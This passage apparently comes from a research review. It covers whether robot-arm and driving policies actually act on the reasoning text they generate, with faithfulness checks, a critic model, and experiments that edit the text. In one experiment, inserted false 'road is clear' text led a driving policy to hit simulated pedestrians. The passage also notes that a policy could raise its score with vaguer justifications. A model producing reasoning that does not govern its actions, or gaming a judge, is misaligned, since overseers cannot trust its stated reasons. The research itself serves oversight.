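Most of these comparisons changed several things at once. ERVLA and the text-first policy produced actions by different methods, and Chen and colleagues' text-free policies learned from different mixtures of examples. Lu, You and colleagues designed a stricter test in *TacitVLA* (October 2026).

The experiments compare pairs of policies trained on identical sequences of images, instructions, reasoning text and actions. In both policies, a vision-language model learns to write the text and an action expert produces the movement. They differ only in the mask, which determines which parts of the sequence the action expert can read. The action expert can read the reasoning text for the current step in one policy but not in the other, called TacitVLA. A third policy with the same architecture was trained without reasoning text.

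Lu and colleagues tested the policies on three robot-arm benchmarks and one driving benchmark. On all four, TacitVLA performed as well as the policy that generated reasoning text before acting, and it responded up to 3.4 times faster. It also beat the policy trained without reasoning text by up to 17.1 points.

The action expert might not need to read the text, because the policy writes it from images, an instruction and a history that the action expert can already read. The text can only put that information in a more convenient form, and a well-trained network may already have one in its internal states.

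Two of the robot benchmarks complicate this result because their tasks require memory, such as counting how many times the robot has pressed a button. On these, the policy adds each subtask it writes to a running list, which it reads at later steps. TacitVLA's action expert has access to every entry except the newest, so earlier text can still influence the arm. Part of the advantage over the policy without reasoning text comes from having the list.

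The other complication is that, during training, the vision-language model also learns to predict a tokenized copy of the action after writing the text. It is therefore trained to go from text to action, even though the action expert that moves the robot never reads the text. This could explain why TacitVLA did so well, while Chen and colleagues gained little from co-training, which keeps text and actions in separate examples.

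On the memory tasks, TacitVLA writes its text while the arm is already moving. A sentence such as "press the button a third time" may closely match the movement it describes, but the policy chose that movement without the sentence, because the mask prevents the words from influencing that choice.

### A task where generating text did help

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion two months earlier in *R^3*. They trained a vision-language model to reason in free-form text and then give a short instruction, such as "move the red block left", to a separate policy that controls the robot. That policy was fixed throughout and received the instruction but not the reasoning.

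The main tests used Language Table, a simulated environment in which a robot pushes coloured blocks into arrangements such as a line or a V. The model first learned from reasoning that Gemini 3 Flash wrote while steering the same robot. It then practised writing its own reasoning, and another model rewarded it when its instruction matched the expert's in meaning. Models that generated reasoning at run time generalized better than those that used reasoning only as a training signal. Wu and colleagues also varied how much the model could write, and concluded that the reasoning helps cause success.

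Several differences could explain why this result departs from Lu and colleagues'. Gemini wrote its reasoning before each instruction, so the text was not a hindsight label. The reward stage favoured reasoning that led to the right instruction, whereas ordinary training only teaches the model to copy a label. The tasks were also harder to solve from a single image, because the model had to track partial progress and notice when an earlier push had failed. Wu and colleagues chose such tasks because they expected reasoning to help little when the current image is enough to determine the next move.

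This fits the results on BridgeData, where text helped most with unfamiliar objects and obstacles. It also suggests that success rates on short tabletop tasks can't always show whether a policy uses its text. If the picture makes the next movement obvious, a policy that uses the text will succeed about as often as one that ignores it.

### Equal success rates and unused text

Policies can keep much of the gain without generating text at run time, which is good evidence that the labels work as a training signal. This doesn't show that the text a policy does generate has no effect on its actions.

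Reasoning dropout trains one network to act both with text, p(a | z, o), and without it, p(a | o). A run without text tests only p(a | o). If a policy puts a carrot on a plate in 80% of runs with text and 80% without, it could be either following the text or ignoring it when the text is present.

The comparison by Lu and colleagues has a similar limit, because it involves two separately trained policies. TacitVLA's success shows that an action expert can do without the current text on those tasks. The other policy learned to act with access to the text and may have come to depend on it, even if both policies reach the same success rate.

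When Chen and colleagues switched off the text, success on the real arm fell by 17 points, which is evidence that generating the text mattered. But this removed everything in the text at once, including the boxes, the movement phrase and the reasons, so the drop doesn't show which sentence was responsible. It also doesn't prove that the arm follows the meaning of the words, or that a sentence with the opposite meaning would have produced the opposite movement.

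Results for a single policy can seem to conflict. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which introduced one such policy, warns that supervised training tends to produce shallow memorisation of reasoning text, and that text without the right connection to the action can be "harmful or decorative". *When Reasoning Helps Action* reports that better reasoning brought this policy only limited gains in task success. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, however, correct text recovered 47.8 points of the success the policy lost to a corrupted instruction. Reasoning text may help much more when the instruction is wrong than when it is clear.

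## Whether the robot does what its reasoning says

Researchers can also compare a policy's text with what the robot does, without changing the text. If the trace includes "move left", they check whether the arm moves left. They can do this with recorded runs and without access to the network's internals. Agreement between the text and the movement doesn't by itself show that the text influenced the movement.

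### What "faithful" means

Foutter and colleagues, whose policies drive cars, separate faithful reasoning from reasoning that only improves performance. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the road. The reasoning trace records that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed, and the car changes lanes. If the reasoning is faithful, these facts determine the manoeuvre, so the car should drive straight on when the tree is gone. But a car that ignored its text and steered by the image would also drive straight on, so passing this test doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful.

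They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the decision depends on the reasoning text, which an experimenter can establish only by changing the text. Behavioural faithfulness means that the text is consistent with the driving, which a reader can judge just by comparing the two.

The trace in their policy has a scene description (z₁), a justification (z₂) and a declared manoeuvre (z₃), such as "yield" with "lane keeping". A mechanistically faithful policy would satisfy

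p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Each part depends only on the part before it, so the image can affect the path only through the words. A real car could hardly drive this way, because the words "lane keeping" don't specify how the road curves. The equation is more useful for breaking a trace into links that a judge can examine one at a time.

### Five checks on one trace

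Take an invented trace in which a car approaches a junction. The scene description mentions a red light, the justification is that the car has to wait at the line, the declared manoeuvre is "stop", and the planned path slows to a standstill within six seconds. The five checks are:

- The scene description has to fit the image. It fails if the light is green.
- The justification has to fit the image too. It fails if there is no line to wait at.
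- The manoeuvre has to fit the justification. "Pass" would fail.
- The path has to fit the manoeuvre. It fails if the car keeps its speed.
- The path has to fit the justification directly. This catches cases in which a broad label such as "speed adapt" suits the path but the stated reason does not.

The formal definition requires the justification to follow from the scene description, but the judge in the experiments compared it with the image instead. A trace passes only if all five checks succeed.

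Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful policy always passes the checks, but they assume that when one part depends on another, the two also agree in meaning. A policy that reliably turned right after writing "left" would depend on its text and still fail. A faithful policy is therefore guaranteed to pass only if it uses words in their ordinary sense.

Passing the test is not enough to show that a policy's actions depend on its reasoning, because the car in the example could brake in response to the red light in the image, regardless of its text.

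The judge was also lenient towards vague text, because it was instructed to mark a justification as consistent with the path if the justification made no specific claim about the car's motion. "Proceed with care through the junction" fits almost any path, so a policy could improve its score by producing vaguer justifications.

### Better driving without better reasons

Before building anything, Foutter and colleagues examined NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models by hand. They compared a version trained only on labelled demonstrations with one that had gone through reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries responses and receives a score for each. They wanted to know whether the version that drove better also reasoned better.

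An annotator looked at the image and both versions' texts for 200 driving scenes, and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each one fit the scene. Separately, the researchers measured which version's planned path was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the road.

Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the annotator preferred the text from the reinforcement-learning version. But it also improved in scenes where both texts were equally wrong and in those where the older version's text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not they fit the scene. The older version planned better paths only in scenes where the text had changed and neither text fit.

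Foutter and colleagues call the connection between reasoning and driving inconclusive, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. Dividing 200 scenes into six categories leaves some categories with few examples. Better paths alongside worse text don't show that the policy ignores its text, because the later version might have learned to turn the same words into a more accurate path.

### A critic called Pinocchio

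Judging traces by hand is too slow for training, so Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio to do it. Pinocchio is a vision-language model with four billion parameters that estimates, for each of the five checks, the probability that the two parts are consistent. The researchers trained it on 40,000 traces. A quarter were labels written by Gemini, a quarter were the driving policy's own output, and the other half contained errors that the researchers introduced by swapping parts between traces or having Gemini insert a contradiction.

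Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 40,000 traces to provide the critic's training answers. Four people judged 100 of them for comparison. When most of the people agreed, Gemini matched their answer in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. On held-out traces, Pinocchio's accuracy against Gemini's answers ranged from 78% to 94%, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally.

The reward for a trace is the sum of the logarithms of the five probabilities. If all five are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the sum is about −5.0, so one strong contradiction outweighs four good links. The researchers combined this reward with one for staying close to the human driver's path and trained a driving policy on about 100,000 scenes from the United States.

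The table compares the resulting policy with three other policies on about 20,000 scenes from Germany. The supervised policy only copied labelled demonstrations, and the others started from it. One was rewarded for its path alone, and another was rewarded when a vision-language model judged its output to be close to the label.

| | Supervised | Path reward only | Label-matching reward | Pinocchio |
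|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all five checks | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |
| Scene description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits image | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Average path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |

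The paper's headline faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are the percentage-point differences in the top row between Pinocchio's 61.4% and the scores of the two policies to its left. These gains are in behavioural faithfulness, or agreement. Gemini judged both these results and the critic's training data, so any systematic mistake it makes could raise both the reward and the final score.

The path-only policy received no reward for its words, but its agreement rose by almost 16 points, mostly on the two checks that involve the path. This is probably because the planned paths moved closer to what human drivers did, and the policy had already learned to describe that in its text. Two outputs that separately approach the same target will agree more often, even if they aren't connected.

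Rewarding policies for linking their text and path didn't raise agreement much either. One policy earned an extra reward if its path was more probable after its own text than after text for a different manoeuvre. It passed all five checks in 43.9% of cases, hardly more than with the path reward alone. Another policy earned a reward if its text made it more confident in its path, and it passed in only 25.0%. The published results don't include how strongly these policies depended on their text, but they suggest that training a policy to depend on its text is different from training its path to agree with that text.

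To test unusual situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add a hazard to 66 German scenes, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the path were each a sensible response, and whether the two responses fit together. The policy trained with Pinocchio passed this last test in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6%. The reported 1.6-fold improvement in responsiveness is therefore a difference of about five scenes against three, which could easily be chance.

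When the path and text were scored separately, Pinocchio's policy changed its path sensibly in 21 scenes (31.8%), but its text correctly identified the hazard and gave a suitable response in only 12 (18.2%). In at least nine scenes, the car reacted well to a hazard that its text had missed or described badly. Vague wording may have helped in some of these. Where it didn't, information from the image must have affected the path without going through the stated reason, which is the bypass that the five checks can't rule out.

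Pinocchio can therefore flag a trace that contradicts the scene, itself or the planned path, but it can't show that a trace without contradictions influenced the choice of path.

### Checking the outcome before the arm moves

Studies of robot arms often use "faithfulness" to mean only that a robot's actions match its stated reasoning. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a faithfulness gap as a mismatch between a policy's textual plan and the physical outcome of its actions. If the plan is to pick up the soup and the arm picks up the cream cheese, there is a gap, whatever the cause.

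Their policy alternates between text and movement the way OneTwoVLA does. It uses subtask labels that Gemini wrote from videos and people checked. When they trained and tested it on the same ten simulated tasks, its plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the arm didn't carry them out.

Their remedy leaves the policy unchanged and adds a check while it runs:

1. The policy writes its next step, such as "pick up the soup", and generates ten different action sequences for it.
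2. Ten copies of the simulator play these sequences forward until the policy is ready to write again.
3. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, compares images from before and after each sequence with the written step and answers whether the step succeeded. The robot uses the first sequence that gets a yes.

The table gives success rates for the policy trained on the largest dataset, with 50 runs per task.

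| Simulated test | Policy alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects in the scene changed | 91% | 98% |
| New camera view and background | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

The check can only select from the sequences that the policy generates. It raised success from 30% to 82% on the task of putting cream cheese and tomato sauce in a basket. With milk in place of the cream cheese, success rose only from 2% to 4%, presumably because there was rarely a good sequence to select. After training on the smallest dataset, the check didn't help with new combinations.

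These figures are probably the best case, because the tests ran in the same simulator that predicted each outcome, so the predictions were practically perfect. A real robot would need a learned model or digital copy of its surroundings, and either would make mistakes. Wu and colleagues also note that GPT-4o misjudges contact between gripper and object and has trouble when one object hides another.

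It is also unclear how much the policy's own plan contributed. None of the comparison methods used GPT-4o to check outcomes against the original instruction, so part of the gain may come from discarding clumsy movements, which would help with or without a plan.

The check lets the text influence what the robot does. If the written step were "pick up the butter", GPT-4o would reject sequences that end with soup in the gripper. But the check would have this effect even if the policy's network ignored the text when generating its actions.

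### How often arms match their words

Without such a check, agreement between reasoning and action varies widely on robot arms. *When Reasoning Helps Action* measured it for DeepThinkVLA's gripper on simulated tasks. The researchers searched the reasoning traces for an intention to grasp or release, which 81% of the traces contained. They then compared the width between the fingers before and during the next ten steps, counting a change of more than two millimetres as movement.

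In 9.0% of cases the fingers moved as described in the trace, in 14.9% they moved the opposite way, and in the remaining 76.1% they hardly moved. The results were worst for traces about releasing an object, where the fingers closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%.

The large share without movement isn't necessarily disagreement, because an arm may need several more seconds to reach an object before grasping it, and a gripper that already holds the object doesn't have to close. A keyword search can't distinguish an action planned for now from one planned for later, which may also explain some of the apparent contradictions. Still, the policy completed 78.9% of its tasks while its fingers went against the text more often than with it, so it probably wasn't basing its gripper commands on the text.

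*CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure for a small policy, also in simulation. The current gripper state given in the policy's text matched the sensor reading 82.7% of the time overall, 97.6% when the gripper was open, and only 29.7% when the fingers were partly closed. But the policy receives the finger positions as an input, and its training labels were based on the same sensor. A match therefore shows that the policy can put a sensor reading into words, but is little evidence of how it chooses the next movement.

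*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) directly trains a robot's actions to match its reasoning. It starts with a policy that writes a movement and a waypoint, the pixel where the gripper should end up. Software computed the training labels for both from the demonstrations. The policy generates each action from random noise, and a small added network learns to pick noise that leads to a better match. For each recorded step, the network tries eight actions and gets a higher reward if the motion fits the movement text and a predicted image shows the gripper at the waypoint.

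This raised the match between the stated and actual gripper command from 69.8% to 91.8% and cut the average position error from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. Task success rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on one simulated benchmark and from 73.5% to 75.5% on another, but each had roughly 500 runs, too few to rule out chance for either gain. Zhang and colleagues also took the training text from the labels, which restate the demonstrated motion. Rewarding a match with that text therefore also rewards copying the demonstrator, and better copying could raise success by itself.

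Some researchers now include agreement between reasoning and actions when they score policies. *DualVLA* (2025) proposes an overall score that includes the quality of the reasoning, the smoothness of the actions and the result of the task, all multiplied by a rating for how well the actions match the reasoning. That rating would not lower the score of a policy whose text merely describes its movements accurately.

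### Why hindsight labels weaken the evidence

Agreement between a policy's text and its actions is weaker evidence that the text guides the actions if the policy was trained on hindsight labels. Those labels already fit the recorded actions, so a policy that learns to copy both is likely to produce text and actions that match, even if it ignores the text when acting.

The labels for Pinocchio's driving policy closely match text to action before the policy is trained. Gemini received the camera image with the car's path for the next six seconds drawn on it in red, a view of the same path from above, and a chart of the car's speed. It then wrote a justification that had to explain the driving without mentioning the path or the charts. A policy trained on these labels learns to write what looks like a reason drawn from the scene and to produce the path that the reason was written to fit.

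A match between text and action is then only weak evidence that the policy follows its text. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the action matches the text in 97% of steps if the policy follows its text, and in 93% if the policy ignores its text but learned both from matching labels. If a researcher initially thinks the two cases equally likely, seeing one matching step raises the odds that the policy follows its text from 1 to 97/93, and the probability from 50% to about 51%.

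Measuring agreement between text and action over many steps would help only if the researcher knew what rate to expect from each kind of policy, and in practice nobody does. A policy that follows its text but controls the arm poorly could agree less often than one that ignores its text but copies the demonstrations well. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared three driving models and found that the meaning of the text didn't guide the driving of the model with the highest agreement.

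The argument assumes that the policy copies its training data well. The supervised driving policy had learned from labels written with the path in view, yet it passed all five checks only 27.7% of the time. Its declared manoeuvre fit its justification in 95.1% of cases, but its path fit the justification in only 43.2%. It had evidently learned to keep its words consistent with each other far better than it had learned to drive. Training on labels that match the path makes it easy for a policy's path to agree with its text without the policy following that text, but doesn't guarantee agreement.

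Observation can be more informative when a policy picks its words partly at random. Suppose it receives the same image a hundred times and writes "go left" in 60 runs and "go right" in 40. If the arm goes left after "left" and right after "right", the image can't explain the difference, so the words, or the random choices that produced them, determine its direction. This comparison isn't possible in ordinary runs, where the image changes along with the text, or with policies such as the one by Lee and colleagues, which always picks the most probable next word.

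### What a mismatch reveals

A mismatch between the text and the movement is more informative than a match. In the example with 97% and 93%, a single mismatch lowers the probability that the policy follows its text from 50% to 30%, because mismatches are more than twice as common in a policy that ignores its text. A slipping gripper or an ambiguous phrase can also cause a mismatch, but a consistent pattern of mismatches makes it unlikely that the text controls the movement.

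Inconsistent text can also be a sign of trouble. Lee and colleagues' policy writes which step of its plan it is on, and the step number should rarely go backwards. In one set of simulated tasks, the number went backwards in 0.8% of cases. When the researchers replaced the policy's recent camera history with copies of the latest frame, the rate rose to 15.2% and task success fell from 100% to 75%. When they blacked out a camera the policy didn't need, success stayed at 100% and the rate barely changed, at 1.2%. A monitor could detect these backward jumps without information about how well the task was going. However, each test had only 20 runs, and the undisturbed policy failed too rarely for the researchers to check whether the jumps predict ordinary failures.

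Agreement between the text and the robot's actions helps a supervisor predict what the robot will do next, even if the text has no influence on those actions. If a robot arm opens its gripper nearly every time the text reads "release", a person working beside it can get a hand under the object in time.

But a test of how well the text predicts the movement covers only the conditions tested. If the text and the movement merely share a cause, they can stop matching without warning in an unusual scene. In one of Foutter and colleagues' altered scenes, which added a cyclist to the road, the policy trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. A supervisor reading the text would have been reassured, but software that compared the text with the planned path could have caught the contradiction before the car moved.

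## What happens when the reasoning text is changed

Agreement can't show whether text guides a movement or merely shares a cause with it, so researchers also change the text and see whether the movement follows. They give the policy the same image and instruction twice, once with its own reasoning trace *z* and once with a replacement *z′*, and compare the two actions:

effect of the text = a(o, z′) − a(o, z)

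### Changing only the text

Factors other than the changed text can alter the action during such a test. A policy that uses flow matching starts each action from random noise, so its action can vary even when its text does not. Experimenters therefore use the same noise in both passes. The insertion procedure can also affect the action, for example by adding a second copy of the marker that opens the trace. To check for this, experimenters remove the policy's own trace, reinsert it by the same procedure and confirm that the action stays the same.

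Another useful control is to replace the reasoning text with random words. Suppose "move right" shifts the gripper by two centimetres, and a string of random words shifts it just as far. The policy is sensitive to its text, but this result doesn't show that it uses the meaning of the words. Showing that requires the gripper to move right after "move right" and left after "move left" more reliably than it does after random words.

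Researchers measure the effect in two ways. In an open-loop test, the robot or car takes its ordinary actions while software calculates at each step what it would have done with different text, so both actions are based on the same image. In a closed-loop test, the robot or car carries out the changed actions. This is closer to real use because small effects can add up, but the images soon differ as well.

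### One human correction per run

Zawalski and colleagues changed the reasoning text of a policy controlling a real robot arm. They used some of the policy's hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup and picking up an object that isn't yellow. Without help, the policy had succeeded in 32% of runs. In the new runs, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT then corrected the reasoning, and the policy acted on the corrected text for five steps before generating its own again. Success rose to 80%.

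Much of that gain could have come from what the person knew. The remark "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner" corrected a location that the policy had got wrong, and "Release the mushroom now!" gave it the right action at the right moment. The person could see the scene, understood the goal and chose when to step in. The 48-point gain therefore reflects both the value of this information and the policy's ability to use it.

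Zawalski and colleagues also gave OpenVLA and RT-2-X one correction per run. Neither policy writes a trace, so the researchers used ChatGPT to add the correction to the instruction. Both improved less than the reasoning policy, which suggests that the information alone was not enough and that the correction was more useful in the trace. But the reasoning policy had trained on millions of sentences about positions and movements, while the other two had trained mostly on short commands like "put carrot on plate". A closer comparison would have put the same correction into the reasoning policy's instruction.

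The main results don't include a run in which the person interrupts but the policy gets its own trace back unchanged. Such a run would show whether pausing, or keeping the text fixed for five steps, helps by itself. Some of the rise in success may also be luck, because tasks chosen for their low success tend to go better the second time. The most informative test would be a deliberately false correction. If the arm went to the back left corner after someone falsely said the screwdriver was there, the person's knowledge could not explain the movement.

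Even with these gaps, a 48-point rise is hard to explain unless the policy used something in the rewritten trace, though it may have used only the movement phrase.

### Acting on part of a trace

A simpler test needs neither a person nor any new text. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, stopped a policy after the first *i* parts of its trace and made it choose an action, Aᵢ. They then compared this with A, the action it chose after the complete trace:

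AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

The right-hand side adds up the absolute differences between the numbers in the two actions. For example, if the complete trace led to a movement of 2 centimetres left and 1 down, and the plan alone led to 1.5 left and 0.5 down, the distance would be 1.0, provided the actions were otherwise the same. Duan and colleagues call this measure action faithfulness, because a larger distance suggests that the action depends more on the missing part of the trace.

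Duan and colleagues measured, over 1,000 steps of simulated tasks, how far a policy's action was from the one it would choose after a complete reasoning trace. They used a policy fine-tuned from the one by Zawalski and colleagues. The distance was notably low even when the policy had no reasoning text at all. Duan and colleagues suggest that the policy could choose similar actions without this text because it was built on OpenVLA, which had learned to act without it.

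The distances for partial traces are harder to interpret. The fine-tuning did not use reasoning dropout, so a trace that breaks off after the plan was probably unlike the policy's training data. A large distance could mean that the policy depended on the missing text, or only that the unusual input disrupted its output. The measure also has no direction, so it can't show whether the rest of the trace moved the arm the way its words implied.

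*Fast ECoT*, which was designed mainly for speed, lets the policy act on text from the previous step while it generates new text in parallel. In simulation, this cut the time per step from 5.0 to 2.2 seconds. Average success was 80.0%, compared with 70.3% for the original method, so using slightly old text evidently did not reduce success. However, Duan and colleagues found that only 8.4% of the plan changed from one step to the next in BridgeData traces, so old text is often nearly the same as new text.

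A policy can do almost as well without its reasoning text but worse when that text is replaced with random text. *DeepThinkVLA* reports average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks of 96.8% with the policy's own text, 96.5% with none and 85.1% with random text. Most of the loss from random text came from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 96.8% to 60.2%.

### Which words move a robot arm

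LIBERO-Goal is unusual because its ten tasks share one scene. The same image could come with an instruction to turn on the stove or to put the bowl on a plate, so the policy has to learn the goal from words.

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* compares several ways of damaging DeepThinkVLA's traces. Swapping object names did more harm than reordering sentences, reversing direction words, adding padding or inserting random tokens. The harm was greatest in LIBERO-Goal. In one run, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but "cream cheese box" replaced "stove" throughout the trace, and the arm lifted the cream cheese. The policy appears to rely mainly on which objects are named in its text, and much less on word order or spatial detail. The insertion procedure also duplicated the markers around the trace, a confound that makes the size of these effects less certain than their direction.

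*When Reasoning Helps Action* tested a version of the same policy and found that it made less use of the text's meaning. The experiment repeated 100 simulated runs with eight kinds of text. Some replacements reversed only one type of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release". The last column gives the share of edited action sequences in which the gripper command differed from the original run.

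| Reasoning text | Task success | Gripper command differed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own | 86% | 0% |
| Correct text | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claim about holding the object reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Stated action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

Changing the reasoning text often changed the gripper command, but the arm did not consistently follow the text. Gibberish changed the command about as often as a meaningful edit did, and reversing the stated action, which should have mattered most, had one of the smallest effects. None of the replacements detectably changed how closely the gripper approached its target, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimetres.

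The experiment had only 100 runs, so it could have missed changes in success of up to about ten points. This may partly explain why changing object names seemed harmless here but harmful in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. The mix of tasks probably matters too, because names should have little effect when the scene already makes the goal clear.

A larger test in *When Reasoning Helps Action* corrected the text while the policy was generating it. Over 1,509 simulated runs, task success was almost unchanged, at 78.3% with the correction and 78.9% without it, although on a separate set of traces the method raised the accuracy of claims about what the gripper held from 69.3% to 90.2%. The outcome changed in 145 runs, from failure to success in 68 and from success to failure in 77. This is about what one would expect if the new text disturbed the arm without guiding it.

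### Agreement and influence in three driving policies

*VLADriveBench*, by Nguyen and colleagues at Uber, provides the clearest contrast between sensitivity and meaning. It tested three driving policies in the CARLA simulator. ORION writes three answers before it plans a path: a description of the scene, a list of important objects and a driving decision. Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo v1.5 each write a single sentence.

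Nguyen and colleagues first compared text and driving without changing anything. Each test had one important feature, such as a pedestrian, stopped car, traffic light or stop sign, and they checked whether the speed change in the text fit the speed the policy commanded. ORION's text fit 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation and the distance. Alpamayo v1.5 dropped to 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a stopped car in its lane, and Alpamayo R1 to 40% within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian. Much of the mismatch arose because the Alpamayo policies slowed early and were already crawling while their text still called for slowing.

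ORION's text had flaws despite the high agreement. Its answers contradicted one another in 14.3% of the 126 traces that Nguyen and colleagues checked by hand, compared with less than 0.2% for the Alpamayo policies. ORION also mentioned nonexistent objects far more often when a pedestrian was in the lane.

The intervention used two roads with no traffic or obstacles, so the image showed little reason to brake. It replaced each policy's text at every step and measured how far ahead the policy planned to travel. Reinserting the policy's own text left Alpamayo's planned path unchanged and shifted ORION's by less than two millimetres.

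The table gives the average change in planned travel distance, in metres, over the next three seconds for ORION and two seconds for Alpamayo. The ORION and v1.5 figures come from the same city road. A negative number means a shorter planned distance, as when braking.

| Inserted text | ORION | Alpamayo v1.5 | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 | −0.35 | −0.04 |
| Stop for a stationary car | Not tested | −0.39 | −0.07 |
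| Stop for a red light | +0.22 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Accelerate | +0.17 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| ORION's own text from a braking step | −0.43 | Not tested | Not tested |
| The same words, shuffled | −0.42 | Not tested | Not tested |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |

### ORION's response to a meaningless word

ORION planned to drive further when its reasoning text described a pedestrian standing ten metres ahead and a decision to stop. In closed-loop tests, this text raised its average speed from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second. Text about an animal or a red light had almost the same effect.

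Nguyen and colleagues did find a text that slowed ORION down. The policy had generated it while braking on the city road, but the driving decision in the text was to maintain speed. Shuffling the words hardly changed the effect.

Shuffling the words would not alone prove that ORION ignores meaning, because the text still contained words such as "stationary" and "car", and a policy might respond to them in any order. Repeating "depicts" gives stronger evidence. The word has nothing to do with speed and appeared in every scene description ORION wrote on this road, as in "the scene depicts an urban street", yet repeating it shortened the planned path by almost twice as much as the original text did.

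ORION also responds partly to the amount of text. Three repetitions in each answer lengthened the path by 0.23 metres, while 150 shortened it by 3.7 metres. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the text calling for acceleration was about as long as the original braking text and had the opposite effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION learned arbitrary patterns from its training data.

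Changing ORION's text changed its path a lot, but warnings of danger made the car go faster. The text and the driving agreed in ordinary runs, most likely because both responded to the same images. A researcher who measured only this agreement would have concluded that the text described ORION's decisions well, and measuring only how much the path changed would not have shown that the car sped up when warned.

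### Alpamayo's response to "stop"

Alpamayo v1.5's planned path changed as the inserted text implied. Inserting "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the path, as did a matching sentence about a stationary car, while a sentence calling for acceleration lengthened it. Results were similar on a second, suburban road.

Nguyen and colleagues report the size of these effects as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by a measure of how much individual results vary. For the two braking sentences on the city road, *d* was −0.98 and −1.04, so the average shortening was about as large as the typical variation. Magnitudes around 0.8 usually count as large.

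The effect grew when the car carried out its plans. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20.1 metres less with the sentence about the stationary car than without it, and 14.9 metres less with the one about the pedestrian. The acceleration sentence made no detectable difference to distance on that road. On the suburban road, v1.5 kept stopping for speed bumps and animals that weren't there and failed to finish in all four attempts, but it finished all four when the acceleration sentence was inserted.

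These tests show that v1.5 uses the decision in its text, but not that it uses the reason. Both braking sentences began with "Stop" and ended with the same reason, and the third sentence began with "Accelerate". The policy might have responded to the first word alone. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report a version with a different reason, no reason or shuffled words for Alpamayo, although shuffling had been useful in their tests of ORION.

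Alpamayo R1 also responded in the right direction, but more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues describe its effects as three to five times weaker than those of v1.5, but the distances in their tables give a wider range. The distances for v1.5 were about 1.6 times as large for acceleration, six times as large for the stationary car and eight times as large for the pedestrian. R1's values of Cohen's *d*, −0.85 and −1.08 for the braking sentences, are similar to those of v1.5. However, they come from averages over whole runs, which vary less than individual steps, so the distances are the better comparison.

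### Obstacles that override the text

On an empty road, little in the scene counteracts text about braking, so Nguyen and colleagues also put obstacles in the simulated road and repeatedly inserted text saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without this text, v1.5 stopped for the obstacle every time.

| Obstacle | Crashes with the false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
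| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

The false text had no effect when a car blocked the lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to visual salience, or how much an object stands out in the image. A policy trained on labels that always match the scene can't learn from them whether to trust the text or the image when the two conflict. In v1.5, which one it follows seems to depend on how obvious the obstacle is. Four runs per condition are too few to distinguish the results for the two pedestrian positions, but the difference between the pedestrians and the car is clear.

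The crashes also show the risk of a policy that uses its text. A false sentence led v1.5 to hit pedestrians that it would otherwise have avoided. ORION doesn't follow the meaning of its text, so it is less vulnerable to that kind of error, but its text is also a poor indicator of its decisions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest catching false statements before they reach the part of the network that plans the path, or limiting how much text can affect safety-critical decisions.

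### Alpamayo on familiar and unfamiliar roads

ORION was trained on data from the CARLA simulator, but the Alpamayo policies were trained on recordings of real roads. CARLA's unfamiliar images probably made the Alpamayo policies interpret scenes less accurately and rely more on the text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of Alpamayo's effects as upper limits. They expect the effects to have the same direction on real roads because the network's design would be the same. That is reasonable, but licensing restrictions kept them from testing it on data like Alpamayo's training data.

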